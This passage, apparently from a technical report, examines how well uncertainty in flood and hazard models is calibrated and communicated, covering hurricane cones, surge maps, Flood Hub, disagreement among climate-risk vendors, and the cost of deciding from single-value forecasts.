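| 100 gauges, 40 years each | 40 | 28–52 | under 1% |

The check is almost worthless at a single gauge, even with a century of data. Pooling gauges helps, but the table assumes that they flood independently. If the 100 gauges flood in groups of ten, because one storm hits a whole region, there could be anywhere from 10 to 80 floods even if the model is sound. The bad model would then pass about 59% of the time. Pooling also tests the gauges as a group, so estimates that are too high on some rivers can offset estimates that are too low on others.

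The 100-year flood level is itself an estimate. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses flood levels with return periods of up to 500 years, estimated by fitting a curve to yearly peaks, for example on the Kamp River. Anyone who tests a model against such a level is partly comparing one estimate with another.

*Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) examined how much data these estimates need. The estimate of the 20-year level settled near its full-record value after about 60 years of records, and the estimate of the 100-year level after about 70. The full-record values may also be wrong.

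Analysts can still compare methods. *Bayesian regional flood frequency analysis for large catchments* (2018) tested a new method for Norwegian rivers at 27 held-out stations, using probability integral transform (PIT) values and a score for the 10-, 50- and 100-year flood levels. The new method did better than the one then used in Norway at all three levels. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that its 100-year floods have a 1% chance of happening each year.

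### The 2026 guidelines for large maps

Sialelli and colleagues wrote their guidelines, dated July 2026, for maps of continents or the whole globe. They say that lower barriers to making such maps have led to many releases without adequate validation. For any map that states its uncertainty, they recommend a minimum set of checks:

- **Coverage**, plotted against the stated level.
- **Standardised errors**, which should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
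- **A proper score**, such as the CRPS, or a score that penalises both missed outcomes and wide intervals.
- **For maps of categories**, such as damaged and undamaged, a reliability diagram, the calibration error and the Brier score. Results for rare categories should come with the number of observations behind them.

Map-makers should report the results separately by region or type of land. They should also run the checks before producing the full map, because repeating a global run takes far more computing than retraining the model.

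All of these checks need observations from the ground or some other trusted source, which much of the world lacks. The guidelines therefore suggest publishing a companion map that divides the area into three kinds of place. In some, observations are dense enough to verify calibration directly. In others, map-makers can only test it indirectly, by removing an entire region from the training data and checking whether the stated uncertainty rises there and still matches the errors. Everywhere else, the documentation should state that nobody has verified the uncertainty.

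Calibrated uncertainty is not yet standard practice. Sialelli and colleagues use two published maps as running examples, and neither provides it. One, a map of forest height, has no uncertainty layer. The other, the crop map WorldCereal, has a confidence layer that its makers say "does not reflect actual accuracy". They checked the cropland map against 50,000 randomly chosen sites, which gives a sound estimate of overall accuracy but doesn't calibrate the confidence shown for any one field.

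A flood map would need a companion map for each return period, showing where the stated uncertainty has been verified. In a valley with 40 years of gauge records, those records should include about eight 5-year floods, which may be enough for a rough check. The companion map for the 100-year flood would mark the same valley as unverified.

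## What do users of forecasts, warnings and damage maps see?

People who have to act on a model's predictive distribution rarely see it. They usually see a number, a colour, a cone or a sentence derived from it, each of which omits some of the information. An older British literature review, *Communication and dissemination of probabilistic flood warnings*, found few warning messages that stated uncertainty explicitly.

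### One river forecast in seven formats

NYU Tandon's example forecast gives a river an 80% chance of exceeding 15 feet, a 30% chance of exceeding 18 feet and a 10% chance of exceeding 20 feet. Suppose serious flooding starts at 18 feet. A forecaster could present this in at least seven ways:

| Format | What the user sees | What it keeps | What it drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single value | "17 feet" | The middle of the distribution | Any sign that the river may flood |
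| Range | "15 to 20 feet" | The spread | Which levels in the range are likelier, and the 10% chance of a higher one |
| Chance of passing a threshold | "30% chance of exceeding 18 feet" | The chance of a serious flood | How bad the flood could be |
| Colour class | Amber, for chances of 20–50% | A rough chance | The difference between 21% and 49% |
| Ensemble traces | 50 lines, one for each possible course of the river | The timing and shape of each possible flood | The percentages, unless the user counts lines |
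| Exceedance curve | The chance of exceeding every level | The whole distribution of the peak | The timing, and whether the next town floods too |
| Words | "Serious flooding is unlikely" | A rough chance | What the forecaster means by "unlikely" |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33%, so the word is correct here. But a resident who takes it to mean 2% may decide not to move a car parked by the river.

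Agencies often combine formats. On the flood map described in ECMWF's *Hydrological Products*, a point turns yellow, red or purple when at least 20% of the ensemble members exceed the 2-year, 5-year or 20-year flood level. A number beside the point gives the percentage. The colour doesn't show a more severe flood if its chance is below 20%, so a point with a 25% chance of a 5-year flood is red whether its chance of a 20-year flood is zero or 19%.

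A percentage can also hide disagreement between models. ECMWF's *Flood Summary Products* describes a map of the chance of exceeding the 5-year level, based on a weighted combination of several weather forecasts. These include 51 runs of ECMWF's ensemble and one run of its learned model, AIFS. A user who sees 30% on the map can't tell whether the learned model predicted a flood.

In the United States, the amount of detail users see in a river forecast depends on which website they open. The national river map colours each gauge by the flood category of its latest reading and its highest forecast level, according to the National Weather Service's *NWS Water Resources Web Factsheet*. A separate National Weather Service viewer shows ensemble traces, hourly probabilities and the chance that the peak will exceed each level.

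### How the hurricane cone is built

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of a storm's centre at intervals up to five days ahead. It draws a circle around each position, and the cone is the outline of the area the circles sweep out. Each circle's radius is the distance within which two-thirds of the official forecast's errors fell over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radii are 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 (370 km) at five days (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The five-day radius for the eastern and central Pacific is 138 nautical miles.

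Much like split conformal prediction, the cone takes its margin from past errors, and it has the same weakness. Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same set of circles, so the cone around the official track would be equally wide whether all 1,000 members of Google's ensemble followed one path or half went to Florida and half out to sea.

By design, about a third of storm centres end up outside their circle. Some of them are still inside the cone, because a storm that moves more slowly than forecast may lie within an earlier circle. The cone covers only the likely path of the storm's centre, so readers who take it for the danger area will underestimate how far the wind and water can reach. The 2026 version also marks watches and warnings inland, while the previous operational version marked them only along the coast.

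The NHC is testing another cone this year, made of ellipses instead of circles. Unlike a circle, an ellipse separates along-track error, where the storm arrives early or late, from cross-track error, where it passes to the left or right of the forecast path. Along-track error matters most for scheduling an evacuation, while cross-track error matters more for choosing which towns to evacuate.

The NHC expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, and bases its two half-lengths on the 90th percentiles of the along-track and cross-track errors. If it calculates the two percentiles separately, the ellipse will contain fewer storms than that. When the errors are independent and follow bell curves, 90% of the errors in one direction lie within 1.645 standard deviations, and the share of storms inside the ellipse is:

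1 − e^(−1.645²/2) = 74%

Under other assumptions the share could be higher, but not above 90%, because the ellipse fits inside a band that contains only 90% of the along-track errors. In the bell-curve case, the ellipse would have to be about 30% longer and wider to contain 90% of storms. The NHC's description does not rule out a joint calculation that avoids this problem. Checking the ellipses against past storms would show what share they actually contain.

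If forecast errors followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the five-day circle would have to grow from 200 to about 290 nautical miles to cover 90% of outcomes instead of two-thirds.

### A surge map for one place at a time

The NHC's storm surge map shows a single water height for each place, the height above ground that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The NHC describes this as a reasonable worst case for any individual location. The heights come from a program called P-Surge, which starts from the official forecast and uses past forecast errors to simulate many storms that differ in landfall location, forward speed, intensity and size.

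The map shows the risk at each place separately, not a worst case for the whole coast. Suppose a storm will put 10 feet of water in one of five towns and leave the others dry, and each town has a 20% chance of being hit. The map shows 10 feet in all five towns, although only one will flood. With 12 towns, each has about an 8% chance, which is too low to appear on the map, so it shows no water anywhere, although one town is certain to flood. A household can use the map to decide whether to leave, but a relief agency that adds up all the shaded areas could badly misjudge the total damage.

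The map also omits the rest of the distribution. Where it shows six feet, the most likely level might be only slightly lower, or the most likely outcome might be dry ground, with six feet a remote possibility.

The NHC's peak surge graphic gives a range for each stretch of coast, such as 4 to 6 feet. The range covers both forecast uncertainty and differences along the shore, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from each. The colour depends only on the top value, so 2 to 6 feet would be the same colour as 4 to 6 feet.

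### Flood Hub, PAGER and Copernicus

Google's Flood Hub is a public map of flood forecasts. Learned models predict river levels and the area that will flood, according to Google's *How Flood Forecasts models work*. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, a guide for researchers based on information from June 2025, describes coloured pins that mark each gauge as normal, warning or danger. For some gauges, another layer shows which areas are likely to be under water. A history layer shows how often land has flooded, but not how deeply.

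Flood Hub hides its less reliable gauges unless the user asks for them. When it shows them, it also displays a notice that the gauges have "varying levels of confidence". Google's data feed for other software also has a yes-or-no label for whether Google has verified the quality of a gauge's model. Google advises caution when the label is "no". According to Google's *REST Resource*, the label is also "yes" for gauges that have no model, so a programmer has to check a second field to avoid counting those as verified.

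These labels describe the gauge and stay the same from one forecast to the next, so they cannot show that tomorrow's flood is harder to predict than last week's. According to Google's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, the forecasts themselves contain one number for each time, with no range or probability.

In March 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities, using a separate learned model that does produce a probability. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* defines it as the chance of a flash flood within the next 24 hours in a square 20 km across, which can contain a whole city. If a flood reaches one street in a hundred, a 50% chance for the square means a 0.5% chance for the average street.

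PAGER, the US Geological Survey's system for estimating earthquake losses, shows users more of the distribution. Its models relate shaking to the deaths and economic losses in past earthquakes. Soon after an earthquake, it issues a green, yellow, orange or red alert. Orange stands for roughly 100 to 999 deaths or $100 million to $1 billion in losses, and red for anything above that. Bar charts beside the colour show the probability of each range of deaths and losses, with each range ten times higher than the last. A relief agency that receives an orange alert might therefore also see a 25% chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

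Damage maps from the European programme Copernicus give a class for each building but no range for the total number of damaged buildings. A rescue team can see from the "possibly damaged" class which buildings the analyst was unsure about, but not whether the analyst thought damage was 20% or 70% likely. The team also can't work out a range for the total by counting the doubtful buildings. If a map marks 500 buildings as destroyed and 200 as possibly damaged, the true number of damaged buildings may be higher than 700, because some buildings that looked intact in the satellite images may be damaged.

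### What banks in Cyprus understood

Kamilaris, Padubidri and colleagues (2025), in *GAEA*, describe three years of running an online map of Cyprus that uses machine learning, among other methods, to rate natural hazards at any address. Three local banks discussed it with the team, and two bought its hazard estimates. The banks wanted the probability of each hazard and the likely cost of repairs.

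GAEA gives each location a class from 1 (minimal probability) to 5 (very high probability of a very intense event). The definitions contain no percentages. Probability and intensity rise together on this scale, so a house with a tiny chance of total destruction has no obvious class. A bank would want to treat that house differently from one with frequent minor floods.

The team wanted to be open about how reliable its models were, but the banks and insurers did not understand the performance metrics. Everyday language and examples worked better. Kamilaris and colleagues suggest sentences such as "We predicted 90% of historic landslide events during the last 10 years".

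That sentence is easy to understand, but it gives no information about false alarms. Suppose analysts divide an island into 10,000 squares, and landslides hit 100 of them in ten years. The sentence would be true of all three of these maps:

| Map | Squares marked as dangerous | Landslide squares among them | Share of marked squares that had a landslide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective | 200 | 90 | 45% |
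| Cautious | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Squares chosen at random | 9,000 | about 90 | 1% |

A bank could use the first map to choose which properties to inspect, but the third would be useless for this. Some marked squares without a landslide may be correct, since a slope can fail after holding for ten years. The bank still needs to know how much of the island the map marks. The word "predicted" is also ambiguous, because the model may have trained on the same landslides and only reproduced them.

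A second sentence would fix most of this, such as "The area we marked as dangerous covers 2% of the island, and just under half of it had a landslide." Google's evaluation of its flash-flood model, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026), includes both kinds of figure. It estimates that official US flash-flood warnings caught 22% of floods, and that 44% of the warnings were followed by a recorded flood. It reports similar results for Google's model in many of the countries that flood most often. The 44% is probably too low, because the flood records come mainly from news reports, which miss some floods. Both figures describe yes-or-no alerts, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

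### Why scientists leave the uncertainty out

In 2022, researchers in New Zealand interviewed 17 scientists who model earthquakes, volcanoes, floods and other hazards, or the losses they cause. Their paper, *Navigating scientific modelling and uncertainty* (Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), concludes that a key barrier is the lack of a generally accepted guideline for communicating uncertainty. Scientists who model hazards and losses mostly use probabilities, while those who study social and economic effects prefer a few scenarios.

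They also disagree about where the uncertainty comes from. One loss modeller blamed much of it on the hazard data, while a hazard scientist worried most about unknown physics. The team found that people tended to place uncertainty outside their own part of the work. When models run in a chain, this tendency can easily leave the total uncertainty unreported.

*From scientific models to decisions* (Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) compares the scientists' answers with interviews of 15 people who make emergency-management decisions in New Zealand. Scientists gave complexity as one reason for leaving uncertainty out. One said the uncertainties were hard enough to explain to other scientists, and there was "no way" the group would try to explain them to a decision-maker. Another said a long chain of models makes it nearly impossible to work out the uncertainty at the end.

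Another reason was fear of losing credibility. A scientist described how discussions of confidence can end with listeners saying "we just don't believe anything because you don't know what you're doing". Others feared misuse. An engineer, whose profession the first study left out of its main analysis, said colleagues often withhold estimates of an event's consequences because people would use them incorrectly and get "a false sense of certainty". Withholding an estimate prevents that misuse, but it may leave the decision-maker without one.

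The decision-makers' complaints suggest that the scientists' worries about numbers have some basis. One recalled scientists saying, after two earthquakes in 2011, that such an event had a 40% chance of happening again, or that it came once in 40 years. This person felt that the figures meant nothing to someone without an advanced mathematics degree. The two statements aren't equivalent, since a once-in-40-years event has a 2.5% chance of happening each year. Either the scientists or the listener may have mixed them up.

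But the decision-makers wanted different things. One asked for a definite percentage. Another used a best case and a worst case, together with local experience. A third, who had received maps of water depth, thought a percentage would have been less useful than knowing what went into the model, such as whether it used old elevation data. The modellers had at least told this person that the maps ignored sea walls.

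The groups interviewed were small, came from one country and were recruited partly through personal recommendations, and the interviews weren't specifically about machine learning. The interviews can show reasons for silence but not how common each is. Still, the banks in Cyprus had similar trouble with the metrics of machine-learning models. Dhungana and colleagues recommend that scientists and decision-makers work together from the start of a model's development. They point to AF8, a New Zealand programme that prepares for a magnitude 8 earthquake on the Alpine Fault, where both groups said working together had made the information clearer.

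## How far do commercial risk ratings disagree about the same place?

A bank that buys one company's risk rating for a building rarely sees how other companies rate the same building. Researchers have found that different companies' ratings roughly agree about whole regions but often conflict about single addresses. Most of the ratings are based on climate models, physical simulations and damage curves, so these findings are more about commercial risk products than about machine learning. But a machine-learning model trained to imitate one of these simulations would also reproduce its disagreements with the others.

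### One hundred properties

GARP sent its 13 vendors a list of 100 properties in the UK, mainland Europe, the United States and Asia, and asked how severely various hazards would affect each one. It specified a single high-emissions scenario, RCP 8.5, so that the results would not differ because vendors chose different scenarios. The main comparison uses a 200-year event in 2030.

Some vendors rated a property as highly exposed to a hazard when others rated it as not exposed at all. GARP compared eight vendors' damage ratios for river and rain flooding across the 100 properties, and the correlations between pairs of vendors ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one vendor's ratios that a straight-line formula could predict from the other's, so that share ranged from 4% to 81%. A high correlation doesn't mean that two vendors predict similar amounts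 of damage, because their ratios could correlate perfectly even if one's were twice the other's at every property.

Different definitions explain some of the spread. At a property in Hong Kong, estimates of the number of days above 35°C ranged from 0 to 192, but the zero came from a vendor that had classed the property as not exposed to heat. Some vendors measured cyclone winds as three-second gusts and others as averages over one or ten minutes. The wildfire measures differed so much that GARP drew no conclusions from them. Different assumptions about global warming don't seem to explain the spread, since vendors that assumed more warming did not consistently predict worse floods.

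Location errors add to the disagreement. In a separate test, GARP gave vendors descriptions of 20 properties, some incomplete, and ten vendors returned coordinates. One vendor placed a Boston shop in Atlanta, 1,507 km from the middle of the other vendors' answers. Fuller addresses generally reduced the scatter, but some remained even with the most complete ones.

GARP itself mistakenly left the minus sign off the longitude of a Scottish property in the main study, which put the property in the North Sea. Some vendors asked about it, some returned no result, some reported hazards for the North Sea location, and some used the address to move the property back to land. Address errors probably explain little of the overall spread in the main study, because GARP supplied coordinates. Vendors can still disagree about a large site because some assess a single point and others assess the whole area.

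The nine vendors that give customers a measure of uncertainty use different kinds. The most common is the standard deviation of an output such as the damage ratio or the average annual loss, followed by extreme percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th. Some vendors provide a score for how well their model reproduces past hazards in a region, which doesn't give a range for any one building. One provides distributions for the inputs so that customers can see how the inputs affect losses, and another provides a full distribution of outcomes from a large ensemble. All these measures describe a vendor's uncertainty about its own results, which GARP distinguishes from the spread between vendors.

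The vendors' flood depths were further apart in metres for rarer floods, but generally closer together relative to the average depth. Suppose the estimates for a common flood average 0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and those for a rare flood average 1 m with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The spread triples in metres but falls from 100% to 60% of the average. Repair costs depend on the depth in metres, so a falling percentage is a poor reason to trust the estimates for rare floods.

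GARP calls its results indicative, because vendors answered a one-off questionnaire without the discussions they would normally have with a customer.

### Post offices and schools

In *Climate risk companies don't always agree*, a study for the nonprofit CarbonPlan, Chegwidden, Koerth and Freeman (2024) asked nine companies to rate 342 post offices and schools in California and New York. Only two, Jupiter Intelligence and XDI, supplied data. The table shows the share of sites where each company's risk score rises by 2100. The chance column is the product of the two companies' shares, which is the overlap expected if their ratings were unrelated.

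| Hazard and sites | Jupiter | XDI | Both | Both, by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire, 128 California post offices | 30% | 33% | 12% | 10% |
| Coastal flooding, 90 New York City schools | 53% | 23% | 21% | 12% |

The 12% and 21% are shares of all the post offices, including the roughly half where neither company's score rose. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal describes the 12% as agreement on "locations where fire risk will increase", which could wrongly suggest that the companies disagreed about the other 88%.

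The fire ratings still agree little more than they would by chance. The coastal ratings agree better than the 21% suggests, because Jupiter's score rises at about nine in ten of the schools where XDI's does, as well as at many others.

The scales themselves cause some of the disagreement. Many of Jupiter's fire scores start in the top class and can't rise further. Among the 56 post offices below the top class on both scales, Jupiter's score rises at 63% of them and XDI's at 38%.

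Chegwidden and colleagues therefore also compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two companies rank all sites in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For 2100, tau was 0.22 for fire and 0.55 for coastal flooding. If there were no ties, those values would mean the companies put 61% of pairs of sites in the same order for fire and 78% for coastal flooding, compared with 50% by chance.

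XDI scores the share of a building's value at risk, while Jupiter scores the hazard itself, such as the yearly probability of a wildfire. A brick post office and a wooden one in the same forest could therefore get the same score from Jupiter and different scores from XDI without either company making a mistake. Karl Mallon, a co-founder of XDI, told Bloomberg that modellers may also differ over whether to include grass fires.

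### Two flood maps of Los Angeles

Schubert, Mach and Sanders, in *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, compared First Street's map of Los Angeles County with two simulations that the team had built. They measured the overlap as:

overlap = area flooded on both maps ÷ area flooded on at least one map

For the 100-year flood, counting water deeper than 30 cm, the overlap between First Street's flood zone and the team's was 24% with the team's basic model and 20% with a version that included about 153,000 street drains. Some of the mismatch comes from size. First Street's zone was 1.91 times as large as the basic model's, so the overlap could not have exceeded 52% even if one zone lay entirely inside the other. The published figures imply that the area the two zones share is about 56% of the basic model's zone and about 30% of First Street's.

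The overlap also leaves out land that is dry on both maps, where most of the county's people live, so it doesn't mean that the maps agree on only one in four or five of all properties.

The estimates were close for the county as a whole. The 100-year flood zone held 495,000 people on First Street's map and 425,000 in the basic model, 14% fewer. Estimates for individual municipalities typically differed about fourfold, or sevenfold once the team included the street drains. The largest typical difference was 18-fold, for the value of property exposed to the 20-year flood.

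The maps also differed on who was at risk. The team's models showed Black residents as heavily overrepresented in the 100-year flood zone and White residents as underrepresented, while First Street's data showed White residents as slightly overrepresented. A city that used flood exposure to decide which neighbourhoods to protect first could reach opposite conclusions depending on which map it used.

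First Street's simulation used a 30-metre elevation grid and assumed how much protection the levees gave. The team used a 3-metre grid and estimated levee heights from laser surveys and other sources. Both used the same federal rainfall statistics, so the comparison tests only part of the uncertainty. According to earlier work by members of the team, uncertainty about the size of the 100-year flood could make the exposed population from 54% lower to 76% higher. Given that range, the closeness of the county totals, which are 14% apart, is weak evidence that either is accurate.

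Schubert and colleagues think their own data are probably more accurate but can't be sure. Two of the three researchers own shares in a flood-modelling company. First Street's Jeremy Porter told Smart Cities Dive that the team had tested an older version of its model, and that First Street's map matched federal flood claims in the city of Los Angeles slightly better than the team's did. Those records go back only about 40 years, and Porter did not expect any 100-year flood map to match them closely. Sanders objected that many Californians with flood insurance live outside flood zones. Los Angeles has had no recent extreme flood to test the maps against.

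Two maps can give each risk class a similar total area but place the classes in different locations, even when one team makes both maps. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) compares two strategies for mapping combined flood and landslide risk in the Indian state of Kerala. The resulting maps disagreed over 48% of the area. Of those 48 percentage points, 37 came from differences in where the risk classes lay and 11 from differences in the total size of each class.

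### Where the differences start

*Why Vendors Disagree* (Steinberg, 2026), a study for the Investor Leadership Network, a group of large investors, tried to trace disagreements to the vendors' methods. Six of the seven vendors that took part had also been in GARP's study, so this is mostly a closer look at the same companies and not an independent sample.

No two vendors named the same two greatest hazards for the three buildings in the test. Six of the seven agreed, however, that extreme heat was the main threat to a warehouse in Singapore. One vendor listed wildfire as a key hazard there, although the warehouse stands in an industrial area with almost nothing to burn. Steinberg suspects that this vendor's model includes fire weather but not vegetation.

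Six vendors also assessed 11 sites on the A4 toll road near Paris for a 100-year flood in the middle of the century. All six predicted water at one low-lying site near the meeting of two rivers. To measure agreement across all 11, Steinberg used a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.008, which means that if vendors were expected to agree half the time by chance, their actual agreement would be 50.4%. However, Steinberg counted any depth above zero as a flood, so a vendor that predicted one centimetre of water counted as disagreeing with one that predicted none. The sites are also close together on one road. If their true risks are similar, even fairly good models will struggle to tell them apart.

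The vendors' answers to a questionnaire point to several possible causes:

- **Climate models.** Some vendors average more than 30 models, while others use four or five for certain hazards. One picks the model with the largest increase for each hazard, such as the wettest for floods and the driest for drought. Its ratings are closer to a worst case than to a best estimate.
- **Elevation.** Even some of the leading elevation maps can be wrong by up to a metre, which is enough to decide whether a ground floor floods.
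- **Damage.** Most vendors divide buildings into three to five broad types. One has 1,500 damage functions covering 390 types of asset, though Steinberg warns that this much detail may not improve its predictions.
- **Money.** Some vendors report financial losses to the fourth decimal place, which Steinberg considers incompatible with the uncertainty accumulated by that stage.

The vendors did not supply tests showing how much each assumption changes their results, so Steinberg can show where the methods differ but not which difference matters most.

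A vendor rating a whole company must first find out what the company owns. The vendors in Steinberg's study listed between 63 and 307 sites for Meta, and between 189 and 949 for the manufacturer 3M.

Financial analysts use such company ratings to test whether share prices reflect climate risk. *Let's get physical* (Hain, Kölbel and Leippold, 2022) compared six scores for 408 large US companies. Three of the scores combined climate models with the locations of a company's assets. The other three came from software that analysed news articles, earnings calls or regulatory filings. Correlations between pairs of scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.49.

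A fifth of the companies is 82. The three scores based on climate models had only ten companies in common among their riskiest fifths, when chance would produce about three. The three text-based scores had three in common, no more than chance would produce. Four of the six scores ranked utilities as the most exposed of 11 sectors, while the one based on news ranked them as the least exposed. Text-based scores partly measure how much people are discussing climate risk at the time, so Hain and colleagues would not expect them to match a model of physical damage.

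### Turning disagreement into a range

When two vendors define a quantity in the same way and their ranges for a building do not overlap, at least one range misses the true value. A buyer with only one vendor's range would not know about the conflict. If several vendors are equally credible, a buyer can combine their ranges as Kondylatos and colleagues combined their wildfire networks, by adding the average of the vendors' own variances to the variance between their estimates.

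Suppose three vendors estimate a building's damage ratio at 5%, 20% and 35%, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Combining the estimates with equal weight gives a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than three times what each vendor reports. James Doss-Gollin, an engineer at Rice University, argues that we don't know enough to estimate future flood risk accurately for every property in even one city (Doss-Gollin Lab, *James Quoted in WSJ Article on Flood Risk Scores*, 2026). If he is right, a vendor that reports a narrow range may be understating its uncertainty.

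The combined range can be too wide if it includes blunders or different definitions. Including the wildfire rating for the Singapore warehouse, for example, would not improve the estimate of risk there. The range can also be too narrow, because vendors share sources. Many of Steinberg's vendors use climate projections that NASA has refined to a finer grid, and several use damage curves from HAZUS, the US government's loss-estimation software. If those curves understate the damage to some kinds of building, the vendors may agree closely and all be wrong. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which publishes HAZUS, advises against applying its loss estimates to individual buildings.

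FEMA uses several commercial flood models together to set federal flood insurance premiums, according to Roychowdhury, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2024). This limits the influence of errors peculiar to any one vendor and makes it harder to pick a convenient answer. Chegwidden and colleagues warn that an insurer with several ratings could choose a high one to justify raising premiums, and a company could choose a low one to reassure investors.

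Steinberg proposes that vendors voluntarily run their models side by side under common rules, as climate scientists already do. Vendors' willingness may depend on anonymity. First Street, Climate X and Riskthinking.AI all took part in GARP's study, which did not reveal which results were whose, but none supplied data to CarbonPlan, which named the companies. Buyers can learn from anonymous results how far vendors disagree, but not whether their own vendor is the outlier.

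## What does it cost to decide from a single number?

Deciding from a single number does harm when the user would have acted differently after seeing the outcomes it leaves out. The harm therefore depends on the user as well as the forecast. A forecast that a river will reach 17 feet may be all that a farmer on high ground needs, but a town behind an 18-foot levee also needs to know the chance that it will reach 19. Most of the evidence on this harm comes from weather forecasts, older river models and simulated choices, but the same reasoning applies to machine-learning models.

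### When protection pays

Suppose a storm is coming, and a household can spend $2,000 on flood barriers and on moving its furniture. Without these precautions, a flood would do $20,000 of damage. Over many such storms, the average cost of doing nothing is the probability of a flood multiplied by $20,000. Protection therefore pays when:

probability of a flood > cost of protection ÷ loss it avoids

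The threshold here is 10%. If the true probability is 20%, doing nothing costs $4,000 on average, twice as much as protecting. But a forecaster who can report only the more likely outcome will say "no flood expected". That forecast will be right four times out of five, but a household that follows it will lose an average of $2,000 more per storm than one that protects. If the precautions would prevent only half of the $20,000 loss, the threshold rises to 20%.

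In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) measured a forecast's value on a scale from 0, for decisions based only on how often the event normally happens, to 1, for decisions made with perfect forecasts. They compared ECMWF's ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast for rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent, and the single forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios.

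A made-up example shows how a fairly good forecast can be worthless. Of 100 storms, 50 have a 2% chance of flooding the house, 40 have a 20% chance and 10 have a 70% chance. That makes 16 floods, if the probabilities are right. A single-valued forecast says "flood" only for the last ten storms. The table gives the total cost of each strategy when an unprotected flood costs $20,000:

| Strategy | Protection costs $1,000 | Protection costs $2,000 | Protection costs $10,000 |
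| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always protect | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Never protect | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Follow the single forecast | $190,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| Compare the probability with the threshold | $70,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |

When protection costs $2,000, following the single forecast costs the same as always protecting. When protection costs $1,000, following the forecast costs nearly twice as much as always protecting. The single forecast does as well as the probabilities only when protection costs $10,000 and the threshold is 50%, because a forecaster who announces only the likelier outcome has in effect chosen that threshold for everyone.

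The same pattern appears in learned weather models. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned a single-forecast model into an ensemble. They tested it on unusual highs and lows in variables such as temperature and wind. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's value was 0.07 for the users it suited best, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble. Some of that gain comes from better accuracy, since the retraining also reduced the error of the average forecast by 11%.

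Ensembles have limits too. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), learned models struggled to provide value on rain and wind for users who would act on a probability below 1%. These users have the most to lose relative to the cost of protection. The models may have struggled partly because an ensemble of 50 members cannot express a probability between zero and 2%.

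The rule also works only if the probabilities are calibrated near the user's threshold. If floods follow 7% of the forecasts that give a 5% chance, a household with a threshold of 10% still makes the right choice, but one with a threshold of 6% doesn't.

Forecast users may be less sure of their own losses than of the weather. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) applies the rule to electricity companies that use AI weather models to decide when to send out repair crews. Under its central assumptions, sending crews early pays if it costs less than $1,546 per county per day. This threshold rises to $15,457 if power cuts cost customers more and early crews speed up repairs by 50%.

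Richardson's *Predictability and Economic Value* points out two further assumptions: that users can put a number on every consequence, and that they care only about their average cost over time. A household with $25,000 in savings might reasonably care about more than the average, because one flood would leave it with $5,000. If it considers each halving of its savings equally bad, its threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. Psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments whether people follow anything like this rule when they see a probability.

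### Why damage at the average depth is not average damage

Loss models often take the best estimate of the water depth and look up the damage at that depth. Suppose a house could get 0, 0.4 or 0.8 metres of water around it, each equally likely, and only the deepest flood gets inside, causing damage worth 15% of the house's value. The damage at the average depth, 0.4 metres, is zero. But the expected damage is a third of 15%, or 5%, so the estimate for a $300,000 house is $15,000 too low.

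The two figures differ whenever the curve relating depth to damage bends within the range of possible depths. In the Texas study, for example, damage is zero below the floor and 23.3% of the value at one foot above it. Suppose the best estimate puts the water one foot below the floor, but the true level is equally likely to be two feet higher or lower. The damage at the best estimate is then zero, while the expected damage is half of 23.3%, or about $35,000.

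Once water is above the floor, the damage curve bends slightly the other way. A flood equally likely to be at floor level (13.4% damage) or two feet deep (32.1%) does 22.75% damage on average, a little less than the 23.3% at the average depth of one foot. Using a single depth therefore slightly overstates the loss in this case. It understates the loss most severely for houses just above the expected water line, and floodplains contain many of those.

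Adding up losses over many houses doesn't remove this error. If the water were expected to reach one foot below the floor in each of a thousand houses, the total loss estimated from that depth alone would be zero, but the expected loss given the uncertainty in depth would be about $35 million, even if the errors in depth were independent.

### How high to raise a house in Pennsylvania

Zarekarizi, Srikrishnan and Keller (2020), in *Neglecting uncertainties biases house-elevation decisions to manage riverine flood risks*, modelled the decision facing the owner of a hypothetical $300,000 house in Selinsgrove, Pennsylvania. The lowest floor is four feet below the level of the 100-year flood, and the owner can leave the house at that height or pay to raise it by up to 14 feet. The flood estimates come from a statistical curve fitted to river records, not from a machine-learning model.

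The team calculated the best height twice. The first calculation used a single estimate for each input: the best-fitting flood curve, one table of damage by depth, a 30-year house lifetime, and a 4% annual discount rate for converting future damage into today's money. The second used many plausible flood curves, two damage tables with a 30% margin around each, three models of future interest rates, and a range of house lifetimes averaging 61 years.

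The first calculation advised the owner not to raise the house. The second advised raising it by 8.8 feet. The table shows the results under the second calculation, with total cost meaning the price of the lift plus the expected flood damage in today's money:

| Choice | Price of the lift | Expected total cost, as a share of the house's value | Chance of at least one flood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
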